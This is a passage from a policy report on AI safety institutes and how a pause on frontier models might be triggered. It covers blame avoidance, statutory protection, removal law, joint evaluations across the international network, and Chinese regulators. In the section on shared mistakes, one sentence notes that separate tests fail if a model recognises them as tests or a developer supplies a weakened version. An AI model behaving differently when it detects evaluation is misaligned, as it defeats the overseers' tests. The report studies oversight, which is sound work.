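The formula leaves out conscience, which presumably matters to many officials, but it shows why the publishing halt matters whatever its motive. Ignoring a warning from CAISI is much safer for the official who received it if nobody outside the government knows about the warning. Shared control similarly protects officials, because when Commerce formally runs the centre and the White House informally directs it, each can say the other should have acted.

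### Evidence from flu, floods and the June order

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new strain of swine flu that had infected about 200 others on the base. David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Ford announced the programme in March. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The government stopped the programme in December because roughly one recipient in 100,000 had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The feared pandemic never arrived, and early in 1977 the new administration's health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

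Califano was new and may have wanted his own director anyway, and the vaccine's side effects probably hurt Sencer more than the missing pandemic did. Sencer's case therefore doesn't prove that false alarms end careers.

The decision to vaccinate also supports the opposite conclusion. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reconstructed it in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Ford acted at odds far below 50%. His aides believed that Sencer's written recommendation would leak if the president refused it, and that he would then be blamed for every death, which is the situation in the last row of the table.

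Broader research on politicians supports the idea that they fear blame. Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argues that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than earning credit. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) sorts their methods into managing the story, shifting responsibility to someone else, and choosing policies that are hard to attack. An official who claims to have had no choice is using the first. After the June order, a White House official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that "our hands were tied", although no law had required the government to act.

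This research shows that officials avoid blame, but not which error they expect to be blamed for. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, comes closer to answering that. It compared American counties' votes in presidential elections with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing beforehand, even though the study estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A successful pause would be preparation of this kind, since nobody would see the disaster it prevented. The comparison is imperfect because voters would be much more likely to notice AI companies halting their releases than a grant for flood defences.

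The June order fits the theory poorly. Lutnick signed a stop order whose basis many security experts rejected, and it did him no obvious harm. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported within days that the order had restored his standing. A senior official said, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." The order mainly hurt one company that was already out of favour, so *F* was small. An industry-wide pause would also hurt the companies whose executives have influence with the president.

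### Why drug regulators lean the other way

Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have long complained that it is too cautious. When it approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but patients who die because it delayed a good drug rarely know that the drug would have saved them. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said in 1974 that he could not find a single case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market, received a medal from President Kennedy.

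Some quantitative evidence supports the complaint. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what risk of approving a useless drug would be best for patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, the best risk was above 20%, compared with the usual standard of 2.5%. The usual standard was too lax for some milder diseases, so the FDA isn't too cautious in every case.

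Both the FDA reviewer and the official who won't call a pause are avoiding the error that people could trace to a decision they signed. The reviewer risks blame by approving a drug, because it can't be sold without approval, while the official risks blame by pausing a model that would otherwise go on sale. If the law required a licence before each release, the same official might well become as cautious about approving models as the FDA is about approving drugs.

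Visible victims can also change the direction of political pressure. AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters in October 1988 to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its approvals over the next few years. Similarly, Damien Bol and colleagues (2021) found that lockdowns in Western Europe increased support for the governing parties that imposed them early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when people could see the danger on the news every night. After an AI disaster with many deaths, politicians would probably be too quick to stop models. An institute would have a harder time getting models stopped if the danger showed up only in its tests.

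### Making a finding harder to bury

**Automatic thresholds** would impose a pause whenever a model crossed a stated line, without anyone having to decide again. The official could blame the rule, so *F* would fall. Stock exchanges already use such thresholds. American trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, as it did four times in March 2020. People accept the halts because they are short and cause little disruption.

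Automatic rules fare worse when their consequences are severe. In 1985 Congress passed automatic spending cuts to shrink the deficit, then loosened the targets two years later and replaced the system in 1990. An automatic AI pause would also repeat every error the test made. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, a 5% base rate and 20 releases a year, false positives would stop the industry about twice a year. That might be tolerable if each one delayed a single release by two weeks, but not if each one halted all training.

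**A duty to publish** raises *M*, because everyone can later see who had the warning. It works best on a fixed schedule. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, but the bureau had already released the figures on the advertised date. The law could require an institute to publish within, say, ten days and let it withhold only details that would help an attacker, which it would give to a legislative committee.

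Freedom-of-information requests are a poor substitute. The White House withheld key documents about its testing framework despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. More testers would help too, since several bodies are harder to silence than one. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the White House to let the Energy Department and the national laboratories test models independently alongside CAISI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

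Publishing an institute's warnings may lead it to warn about everything if it is blamed for dangers it misses but loses nothing from a pause. It should attach a probability to each warning, so that people can check after a few years how often the warnings it rated at 20% came true.

**Protected terms** would let a director publish bad news without fear of dismissal. A fixed term alone does little. The commissioner in the labour statistics case was dismissed less than halfway through a four-year term. The law would have to limit the reasons for removal, but the US Constitution restricts such limits. The Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful agency from dismissal at will. A director who only tests models and orders nothing would have a somewhat stronger claim to protection, which is another reason to keep the finding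 separate from the order.

**A written rejection** leaves the decision with the minister but requires the minister to sign it. Britain already has a version of this for government spending. When a minister wants to spend money in a way that the department's top official considers improper or poor value, the official can demand a written direction, which normally becomes public. In June 2015 two ministers gave such a direction for a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company, which closed about six weeks later. The requirement didn't prevent a bad decision, but it made clear who was responsible. In the United States, the Transportation Secretary must answer the accident investigators' recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

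Ninety days is far too long for a frontier model. A law could instead delay a release for two weeks once the institute makes a finding, unless the minister lifts the hold in writing. Lifting it would then require a signature, as approving a drug does. Of these remedies, this seems the most promising for a single release, because it changes the official's incentives without taking away the official's power. Both countries would need to pass a statute.

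### The case for leaving politicians the last word

The 10 and the 1,000 in the table are value judgments about how much a delayed medicine, a lost job or a weaker military position counts against a small chance of catastrophe. A scientist at CAISI may be the best person to estimate *p*, but has no special claim to choose the other numbers for everyone else. Voters can remove a president who chooses badly but not a laboratory director, least of all one with a protected term. Companies and the public may also be more willing to obey a long pause if an elected official has defended it.

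Experts have blind spots too, since they may share social ties with the companies or overrate the one danger they study. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should hand decisions to independent bodies only when the goal is clear and the decision doesn't involve large choices about who wins and loses. A two-week hold on one dangerous model might pass that test, but a six-month halt to training at every frontier developer almost certainly would not.

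Elections punish some mistakes much more reliably than others, which weakens the democratic case for political override. When voters don't reward prevention, a president has little reason to order it, and the foreigners and future generations who might suffer most from a failure to pause can't vote. Many countries have faced a milder form of this problem with interest rates, which politicians are tempted to cut before elections. In Britain, ministers set the inflation target and the Bank of England sets the rate. Ministers could likewise set the danger thresholds before they know which company will cross one first, and keep the right to refuse a pause as long as they do so in writing.

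Even then, the outcome would not reliably show whether a refusal had been right. If an institute correctly put the chance of disaster at 5%, a president who ignored it would look wise 19 times out of 20.

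## Whether an institute survives a change of government

CAISI and UK AISI have both been through a change of governing party and still test models. But the American institute lost its director, its original purpose and much of its standing in the process, while the British one continued much as before.

### The American change of 2025

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave NIST a list of tasks on AI testing, and two days later his administration announced an institute to carry them out. The Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The repeal removed the institute's instructions but didn't abolish the institute, because a Commerce Secretary can run an office inside NIST without an executive order.

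The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. The same month, the administration excluded the institute's staff from its delegation to an international AI summit in Paris, and news reports said that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. Cuts on that scale could have severely reduced the institute's staff, most of whom were recent hires. In March NIST dropped "AI safety" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside research partners. The new name and the duty to help American industry followed in June.

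The working arrangements lasted better. CAISI stayed inside NIST, kept the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until it renegotiated them, and continued testing. But it seems to have published no full evaluation of a model between December 2024 and September 2025. If a dangerous model had appeared in spring 2025, the testers could probably still have examined it, but they would have struggled to be heard by the officials who had to act.

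Everything that survived was voluntary, so developers had little reason to oppose it. A pause would be much less likely to survive a change of government, because the companies it bound would ask the new president to end it.

### Britain in 2024

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created UK AISI, and Labour won the election of July 2024. In August the new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but it kept the institute, its chair and its work. By November the institute had published its joint report with the Americans on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Labour renamed the institute and narrowed its focus in February 2025, and has since changed prime ministers without closing it.

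Party politics probably explains the difference. The law can't, because neither institute had a statute. Labour had promised to go further than the Conservatives on AI safety, whereas the Republicans had campaigned against the executive order behind the American institute. UK AISI has therefore never faced a government that came to power opposed to it. But British ministers tend to close agencies that earlier ministers created, and good performance doesn't seem to save them. The next general election is due by August 2029.

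### How long American agencies last

Government agencies often close, despite the common claim that they never do. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, studied 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had closed by the end of 1997. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure used in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies existed for a combined total of roughly 6,550 years, so an agency had about a 3.8% chance of closing each year, or about one in seven over a four-year presidential term.

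Lewis then estimated what raises or lowers the yearly risk. Three of the results bear on CAISI:

| Circumstance | Effect on yearly risk | CAISI in 2025–26 | CAISI from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | About half | No | No, unless a bill passes |
| The president's party differs from the founding president's | Up by about 67% | Yes | Yes |
| One party holds the presidency and Congress | About double | Yes | No |

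On these figures, CAISI's risk was about 3.3 times as high in 2025 as in 2024, when Biden was president and Congress was divided. A second version of the model gives a ratio of about 2.6. The risk should fall by roughly half in January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress, and a statute would halve it again.

These numbers are only a rough guide for an office like CAISI. Lewis took the list of agencies from an official government manual and left out research institutions and offices too small to appear there, so CAISI might not have been included. The data also stop in 1997. And Congress may write statutes mainly for agencies that already have support in both parties, in which case some of the protection that seems to come from the statute comes from that support.

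CAISI's age may increase its risk of being closed. Carpenter and Lewis argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that politicians close an agency only after learning what it does, so the risk doesn't fall steadily as the agency gets older. CAISI is three years old, and politicians have only recently begun to learn what it does.

The definition of closure matters even more here. An agency that changed only its name counted as surviving. It counted as closed if it lost all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed. By this standard CAISI survived 2025, since it stayed in the same location despite its new name and mission. Yet a changed mission is what would stop an institute from making an unwelcome finding.

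The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, one of Lewis's cases, is uncomfortably similar to an AI safety institute. It was a technical office inside the Agriculture Department, and it had angered members of Congress, in part with its gloomy forecasts of cotton prices. When the Eisenhower administration came in, the new secretary abolished the bureau and split its work between two other offices, so the department could still produce forecasts.

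### What a statute would and would not protect

If Congress put CAISI into law, a president or Commerce Secretary could no longer lawfully abolish it with a memo. The office would also gain allies on the committees that wrote the law. But Congress could still stop funding it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, its own scientific advisory body, by law in 1972. After Republicans won both chambers, they stopped funding it in 1995, and it closed even though the law wasn't repealed. An administration might also disregard the statute. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which existed by statute, without an act of Congress.

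Representative Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act is the bill closest to giving CAISI a basis in law. He introduced it on 18 June 2026 with three other Republicans and a Democrat, Valerie Foushee, and Roll Call reported that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise its $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte wanted $100 million, and the committee's chairman also thought $20 million was too low, but Obernolte withdrew an amendment to raise the figure.

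Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text prepared for that vote, the centre would:

- test American models, and those of foreign adversaries, for national and economic security risks
- make voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified testing
- work on defences against jailbreaks, theft of models and similar attacks
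- track how American models compare with those of adversaries
- publish a definition of the AI systems it covers within 180 days

Two provisions would have helped in June 2026. The first would give the director a seat in any White House process on AI policy and the power to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The second would let the director publish evaluations at his or her discretion, subject to NIST's normal review. A superior could still pressure the director, but an order to stop publishing would be harder to defend.

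The rest of the bill offers much less. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The centre would have no regulatory or enforcement authority, a limit the committee advertised in *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The section would expire five years after enactment. If it became law in 2027, it would keep CAISI in place through the change of president in January 2029, then lapse in 2032 unless Congress renewed it.

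The confidentiality clause could seriously weaken a pause. If a developer gave the centre information, no government in the United States, federal or local, could use it to "regulate an activity" of that developer related to the information. Suppose a company hands over a model and its internal records, and CAISI finds the model dangerous. If the Commerce Department then issued an order based on that finding, the company would argue that the law forbade it. The government could reply that test results are CAISI's own work, not information from the company. That argument might succeed for the results, but it would be hard to make for training logs or records of internal use. The clause would encourage companies to be candid, which is presumably its purpose, but it would do so by preventing the government from basing orders on findings that rely on what they disclose.

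The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would create a similar centre. A draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop, but it is more contentious because it would also override many state AI laws. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would require NIST to set up the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor.

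Democrats won both chambers in November, with about 255 seats in the House and at least 54 in the Senate (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Some of the industry wants action too, and Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

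A modest bill like Obernolte's therefore has a decent chance in 2027, since it already had support from both parties. A bill that let CAISI trigger a pause would be much harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over about six Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives. The new majority can act sooner through oversight, because from January its committee chairs will be able to subpoena CAISI's unpublished findings.

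### Dismissal after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to protect an agency from presidents by giving it several commissioners whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1935 but overruled that decision by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

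The Court reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases or suing. The president must control that power, and so must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. This reasoning clearly covers an official who orders AI companies to stop training, so Congress almost certainly can't give a commission the power to order pauses and also protect its members from dismissal.

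The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only monetary policy should get this treatment. An AI safety institute that dates from 2023 has little history to support a similar claim.

A director who only tests models still has a stronger claim to protection from dismissal. The Court didn't decide whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official and hold limited authority. CAISI's director might qualify, and testing a model with its developer's consent hardly counts as enforcing a law. The argument weakens if Congress gives CAISI the power to demand access. An American institute may therefore have to give up power to stay independent, because each power that makes it more useful as a trigger also makes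 its director easier to dismiss.

Congress can still set procedural rules, and the Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate confirmation, a quorum (a minimum number of members present), or a supermajority vote before an agency acts. The effect on a pause depends on whether the rule applies to calling it or lifting it. If calling a pause required a quorum, a president could prevent one by dismissing enough members, much as the National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum after President Trump removed a member in January 2025. If lifting a pause required a quorum, the same dismissals would leave it in place, though a president might still tell officials not to enforce it.

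### When a pause crosses an election

A six-month pause that begins at a random point in a four-year presidential term has a one-in-eight chance of running past the next inauguration, and a two-year pause has a one-in-two chance. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, so even a short pause can outlast the officials responsible for it.

Developers will consider whether the next government might cancel a pause before the current one leaves office. Suppose a pause in training costs a company $100 million a month until it fixes its safeguards, which takes two months and costs another $800 million. Fixing them immediately costs $1 billion in all. If a new president takes office in three months, the company can instead wait, at a cost of $300 million, and hope the pause is cancelled before it has to make the repairs. Waiting is cheaper on average if the company thinks the chance of cancellation is above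 30%. If the inauguration is a year away, waiting costs $1.2 billion, so the company is better off starting the repairs. The same order can therefore lead a company to fix a safety problem early in a presidential term but only leave its chips idle near the end of one.

Doubt also spreads between companies, because a developer that expects a rival to hire staff and prepare a training run for the day after the inauguration will probably do the same. Congress could reduce the doubt by writing the pause, and the test that ends it, into a statute that a new president couldn't simply revoke. A pause based only on an executive order would depend on support from both parties, and developers would know from the 2025 repeal how quickly that support can change.

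## A network of institutes as a joint trigger

A new American president can replace CAISI's director, but not the heads of the institutes in London, Tokyo or Singapore. Ten institutes and government offices already belong to an international network, and no single government could easily suppress a joint finding of danger. So far the members have mainly compared testing methods. The network has no treaty, no budget of its own and no rule for reaching decisions, so it has no agreed way to make such a finding.

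### What the Network does

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the Network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had signed its founding document and might have joined, but the last place went to Kenya, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US as the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

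The network's mission statement, which Canada's ISED published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), is a list of plans. Members might share their own evaluation results "as appropriate", but they took on no duty to test a model or to act on a result. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million in funding at the launch, but it was for research on AI-generated content.

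In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, as the British and American institutes had already done with their own. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on, including that others should be able to repeat an evaluation. They had not settled which results to share, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

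The guide covers tests that software can score. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and how to interpret results. A joint finding would consist mostly of interpretation. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Recent joint tests have each involved two institutes. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) examined how agents handle sensitive data in ordinary use, and the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

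### How far institutes agree about the same model

The Network has published three larger joint exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) worked out which members ran the models in each, and found no exercise after July 2025.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, and questions in 14 languages | Best performance in English |
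| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, UK | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, and hacking | Safeguards slightly weaker outside English |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK, France, South Korea, Australia, EU | Unnamed models acting as agents | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking | Two agents behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of fraud and leak tasks |

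The members used these exercises to improve their methods, not to judge the models. The first exercise best indicates whether institutes would agree, because three of them gave the same model the same tests. On school mathematics, the American institute scored the model at 96.4%, the British at 94.8% and the Singaporean at 89.9%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). By comparing code and transcripts, the three traced the gap to how their software extracted the answers and how much text it let the model write. Fixing this raised Singapore's score to 96.2%.

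The institutes' results differed more on the reading test, on which the American institute gave the model 82.7, Singapore's gave it 77.5 and Britain's gave it 73.3. The American testers had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions. If the danger threshold had been 80, only the American institute would have reported that the model crossed it.

A majority vote would then have produced the wrong answer, because the model could score 82.7 when someone prompted it properly. For tests of ability, one valid high score should outweigh two low ones. The other institutes should try to reproduce the high score and check it for errors.

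The choice of test matters more than the instructions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models solved more than half of one set of hacking exercises but only about a tenth of a harder set, while changing the instructions had no significant effect. The report also contains an inconsistency that a developer's lawyer could use to challenge it. In the analysis, Model E does worse when testers make its answers more random, but in the summary it is Model F.

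### Two institutes, three or ten

Suppose, as in the earlier single-institute example, 5% of new models are dangerous, and each institute catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Suppose also that the institutes' errors are independent.

If two institutes must both raise the alarm, they catch 64% of the dangerous models (0.8 × 0.8) and wrongly flag 1% of the safe ones (0.1 × 0.1). Out of 1,000 models, that gives 32 true alarms and 9.5 false ones. A joint alarm is therefore right about 77% of the time, but the pair misses 36% of the dangerous models.

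With three institutes, the rule could be that any two are enough. All three catch a dangerous model 51% of the time, and exactly two catch it another 38%, so the group misses only about 10%. It wrongly flags 2.8% of safe models. The same method gives the other rows:

| Rule | Chance that an alarm is real | Dangers missed | False alarms in 20 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institute alone | 30% | 20% | 1.9 |
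| Either of two | 21% | 4% | 3.6 |
| Both of two | 77% | 36% | 0.2 |
| Any two of three | 63% | 10% | 0.5 |
| All three | 96% | 49% | 0.02 |
| All ten | Nearly 100% | 89% | Almost none |

A two-out-of-three rule is better than a single institute in every column, but it requires two more test campaigns. International bodies without a voting rule tend to work by consensus, and consensus among all ten members would be nearly useless as a trigger because a single institute's miss would block the alarm.

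The best rule also depends on what the alarm sets off. If it only delays one release by two weeks, an alarm from either of two institutes might be enough, since that rule misses just 4% of the dangers. The other institutes could use the two weeks to run their own tests. A pause in training at every frontier developer would need at least the two-out-of-three rule.

### When the institutes make the same mistakes

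If the institutes share tests, data or suppliers, the table overstates the chance that a joint alarm is real. Suppose that in half of all cases every institute gets the same result because they all relied on the same flawed test, and that in the other half their mistakes are independent. That chance then falls from 77% to 41% when both of two institutes must agree, and from 63% to 41% under the two-out-of-three rule. Even if they share a result in only a fifth of cases, the figures drop to 56% and 52%. If they always share a result, a joint alarm is no more reliable than an alarm from one institute.

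The Network has been moving towards shared tools. In the second exercise, members agreed in advance on how to instruct the model in the hacking tests, which saved time reconciling results afterwards, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). In the third exercise, the British, Australian and EU testers used the same two sets of hacking tasks. The United States did not take part, but CAISI had supplied the version used for one of the sets.

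That made the results easy to compare, but it also meant that all three inherited the same faults. The instructions for one task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real name was "encrypt.py", which ruined four attempts out of ten. Seah and colleagues searched the transcripts of one set of exercises for signs of such faults and found them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. More capable models would probably have worked around them, but faults like these can make a model look weaker than it is, so three institutes could agree that a dangerous model was safe.

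Automated graders are another shared weakness. In the third exercise, the graders disagreed with human reviewers about the agents' behaviour in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually too lenient. Institutes can also share suppliers. Scale AI developed its chemistry questions with CAISI, and the head of South Korea's institute said in 2025 that he planned to deepen the institute's partnership with Scale AI (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*).

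The institutes could avoid this and still get comparable results. They could agree on one definition of the danger and one threshold, then each build at least one test that the others never see. However, separate tests would not help if the model recognised all of them as tests, or if the developer gave every institute the same weakened version of the model.

### What stands in the way of a joint finding

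**Secrecy** would make disagreements between institutes harder to settle. In 2024, the three institutes settled theirs by exchanging code and transcripts, which they could do freely because the model's weights were public. CAISI could not simply hand Kenya or Singapore the results of a classified hacking test. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States share intelligence under an existing arrangement, but the other six members are not part of it.

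Even the British and American institutes have published unevenly. When they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they released only the American results on biology, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Members could exchange verdicts and probabilities without the underlying evidence, but then nobody would catch an error like Singapore's.

**Access** is uneven as well. Nearly all the models in the three exercises had public weights, so members could test them without the developer's permission. They would need permission to test an unreleased model. If the rule requires two of three institutes to raise the alarm and the developer refuses access to one, the other two must both raise it, and the share of dangers missed rises from 10% to 36%. If the developer refuses two, the rule cannot be met. The institute with access could host testers from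 the others, if the developer allows it.

Not every member could use that access. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise, although Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third. The reports don't show whether this was by choice. An institute that only reviews other people's transcripts can still cast a useful vote, but that vote isn't based on an independent test.

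**Members without frontier developers** would lose less from a pause in training than the United States. They may therefore judge the evidence more neutrally, but American officials could reasonably object that these members are voting to stop another country's industry. Seats are also distributed unevenly, because France and the EU each have one even though the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in France too.

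**The United States** has more influence over a pause than its single vote suggests, because most of the developers in question are American. A nine-to-one vote could lead to a training pause if Kenya were the dissenter, but hardly if the United States were. China, which has the other large group of developers, is outside the Network. CAISI also isn't a neutral participant, since NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

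### From a joint finding to national orders

If the Network did make a finding, each government would still have to issue its own order. The US government could quickly restrict exports of the model's weights, the European Commission could treat the finding as grounds for opening its own evaluation, and the UK government could do very little. The likely result is mismatched restrictions on release while training continues.

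Governments could close some of the gaps by writing orders that take effect only when named partners have issued theirs, as many treaties do. No country would then have to stop its developers alone, but the pause could not begin until the slowest partner had issued its order.

The political will for this is hard to judge. In November 2026 governments declared in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. Nichols's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reports that Canada, Anthropic and OpenAI signed. But the declaration is a diplomatic statement, and a government that ignored a joint finding would break no law.

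Aviation offers a more encouraging precedent. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the second fatal crash of that model in five months, China grounded the aircraft the next day. Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. The American regulator said that evening that it saw no basis for grounding the plane, then grounded it on 13 March. The regulators acted without holding a vote, but the two crashes had killed 346 people, and each regulator already had the power to close its own airspace. An AI institute would be asking governments to act on a test result, and most institutes have no equivalent power.

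### What a joint finding could still add

A joint finding would be harder for one government to suppress. If the White House told CAISI to say nothing, UK AISI could still publish. If each government would suppress an unwelcome result half the time, and they decided independently, both would suppress it only a quarter of the time. But they may not decide independently, since the White House has already disrupted UK AISI's access to new models once.

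Joint reports can also make it easier to suppress findings if every member has to approve publication. If each of ten members has a 10% chance of objecting, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Members would need the right to publish their own results when the group can't agree, and to record dissents in joint reports.

Companies and governments would also find it harder to dismiss a joint finding as protectionism. If the European Commission alone restricted an American model, Washington would probably call it a trade barrier. After the United States and Canada complained about Europe's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled against the ban in 1998 because it did not rest on a proper risk assessment. Washington could less easily object to a Commission decision if CAISI had found the same danger in its own tests.

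## Whether Chinese authorities could call or join a pause

China isn't a member of the Network, so its developers could continue towards the same danger even if every member paused. Chinese officials could probably halt public releases across their industry within days, and perhaps training too. But no Chinese body is responsible for deciding whether a model is too dangerous, and foreigners would struggle to confirm that training had stopped.

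### Who gives orders and who studies the risk

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main AI regulator. Its director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*. The party commission above the CAC includes Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff, so a warning from the CAC could reach Xi quickly.

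Other ministries can give orders in their own fields. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy, the Ministry of Public Security enforces network security, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans computing infrastructure. China's experts on frontier risks appear to have far less authority than these bodies, according to the Washington think tank SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

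The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the Chinese body that most resembles a foreign AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its origins. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and doesn't test models itself, though several members do. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also trains its own models, so it isn't a disinterested tester.

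TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes standards and voluntary frameworks under the CAC's guidance. Its standards matter in practice because the CAC relies on them in its security assessments.

Asia Society calls this split an "expertise-authority gap" and finds a similar one in Washington. It adds that Chinese testers don't seem to work as closely with developers as CAISI does.

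### What the law allows

The CAC's clearest power over releases comes from the interim measures on generative AI that it issued with six other agencies in 2023. They work as follows:

1. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, which covers most public chatbots, the developer carries out a security assessment and files with the CAC.
2. Officials can inspect the service and require the developer to explain its training data and algorithms.
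3. If the service breaks the rules, they can order the developer to correct it.
4. If the developer refuses, or the violation is serious, they can suspend the service.

The CAC could therefore pause new public services by no longer accepting filings. Chinese regulators did something similar with video games when they approved no new titles for about nine months in 2018, and again from July 2021 to April 2022.

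However, the measures exempt development that doesn't serve the Chinese public, so they don't cover training or internal use. They also don't clearly cover a company that only publishes a model's weights. Many of the best Chinese models spread this way.

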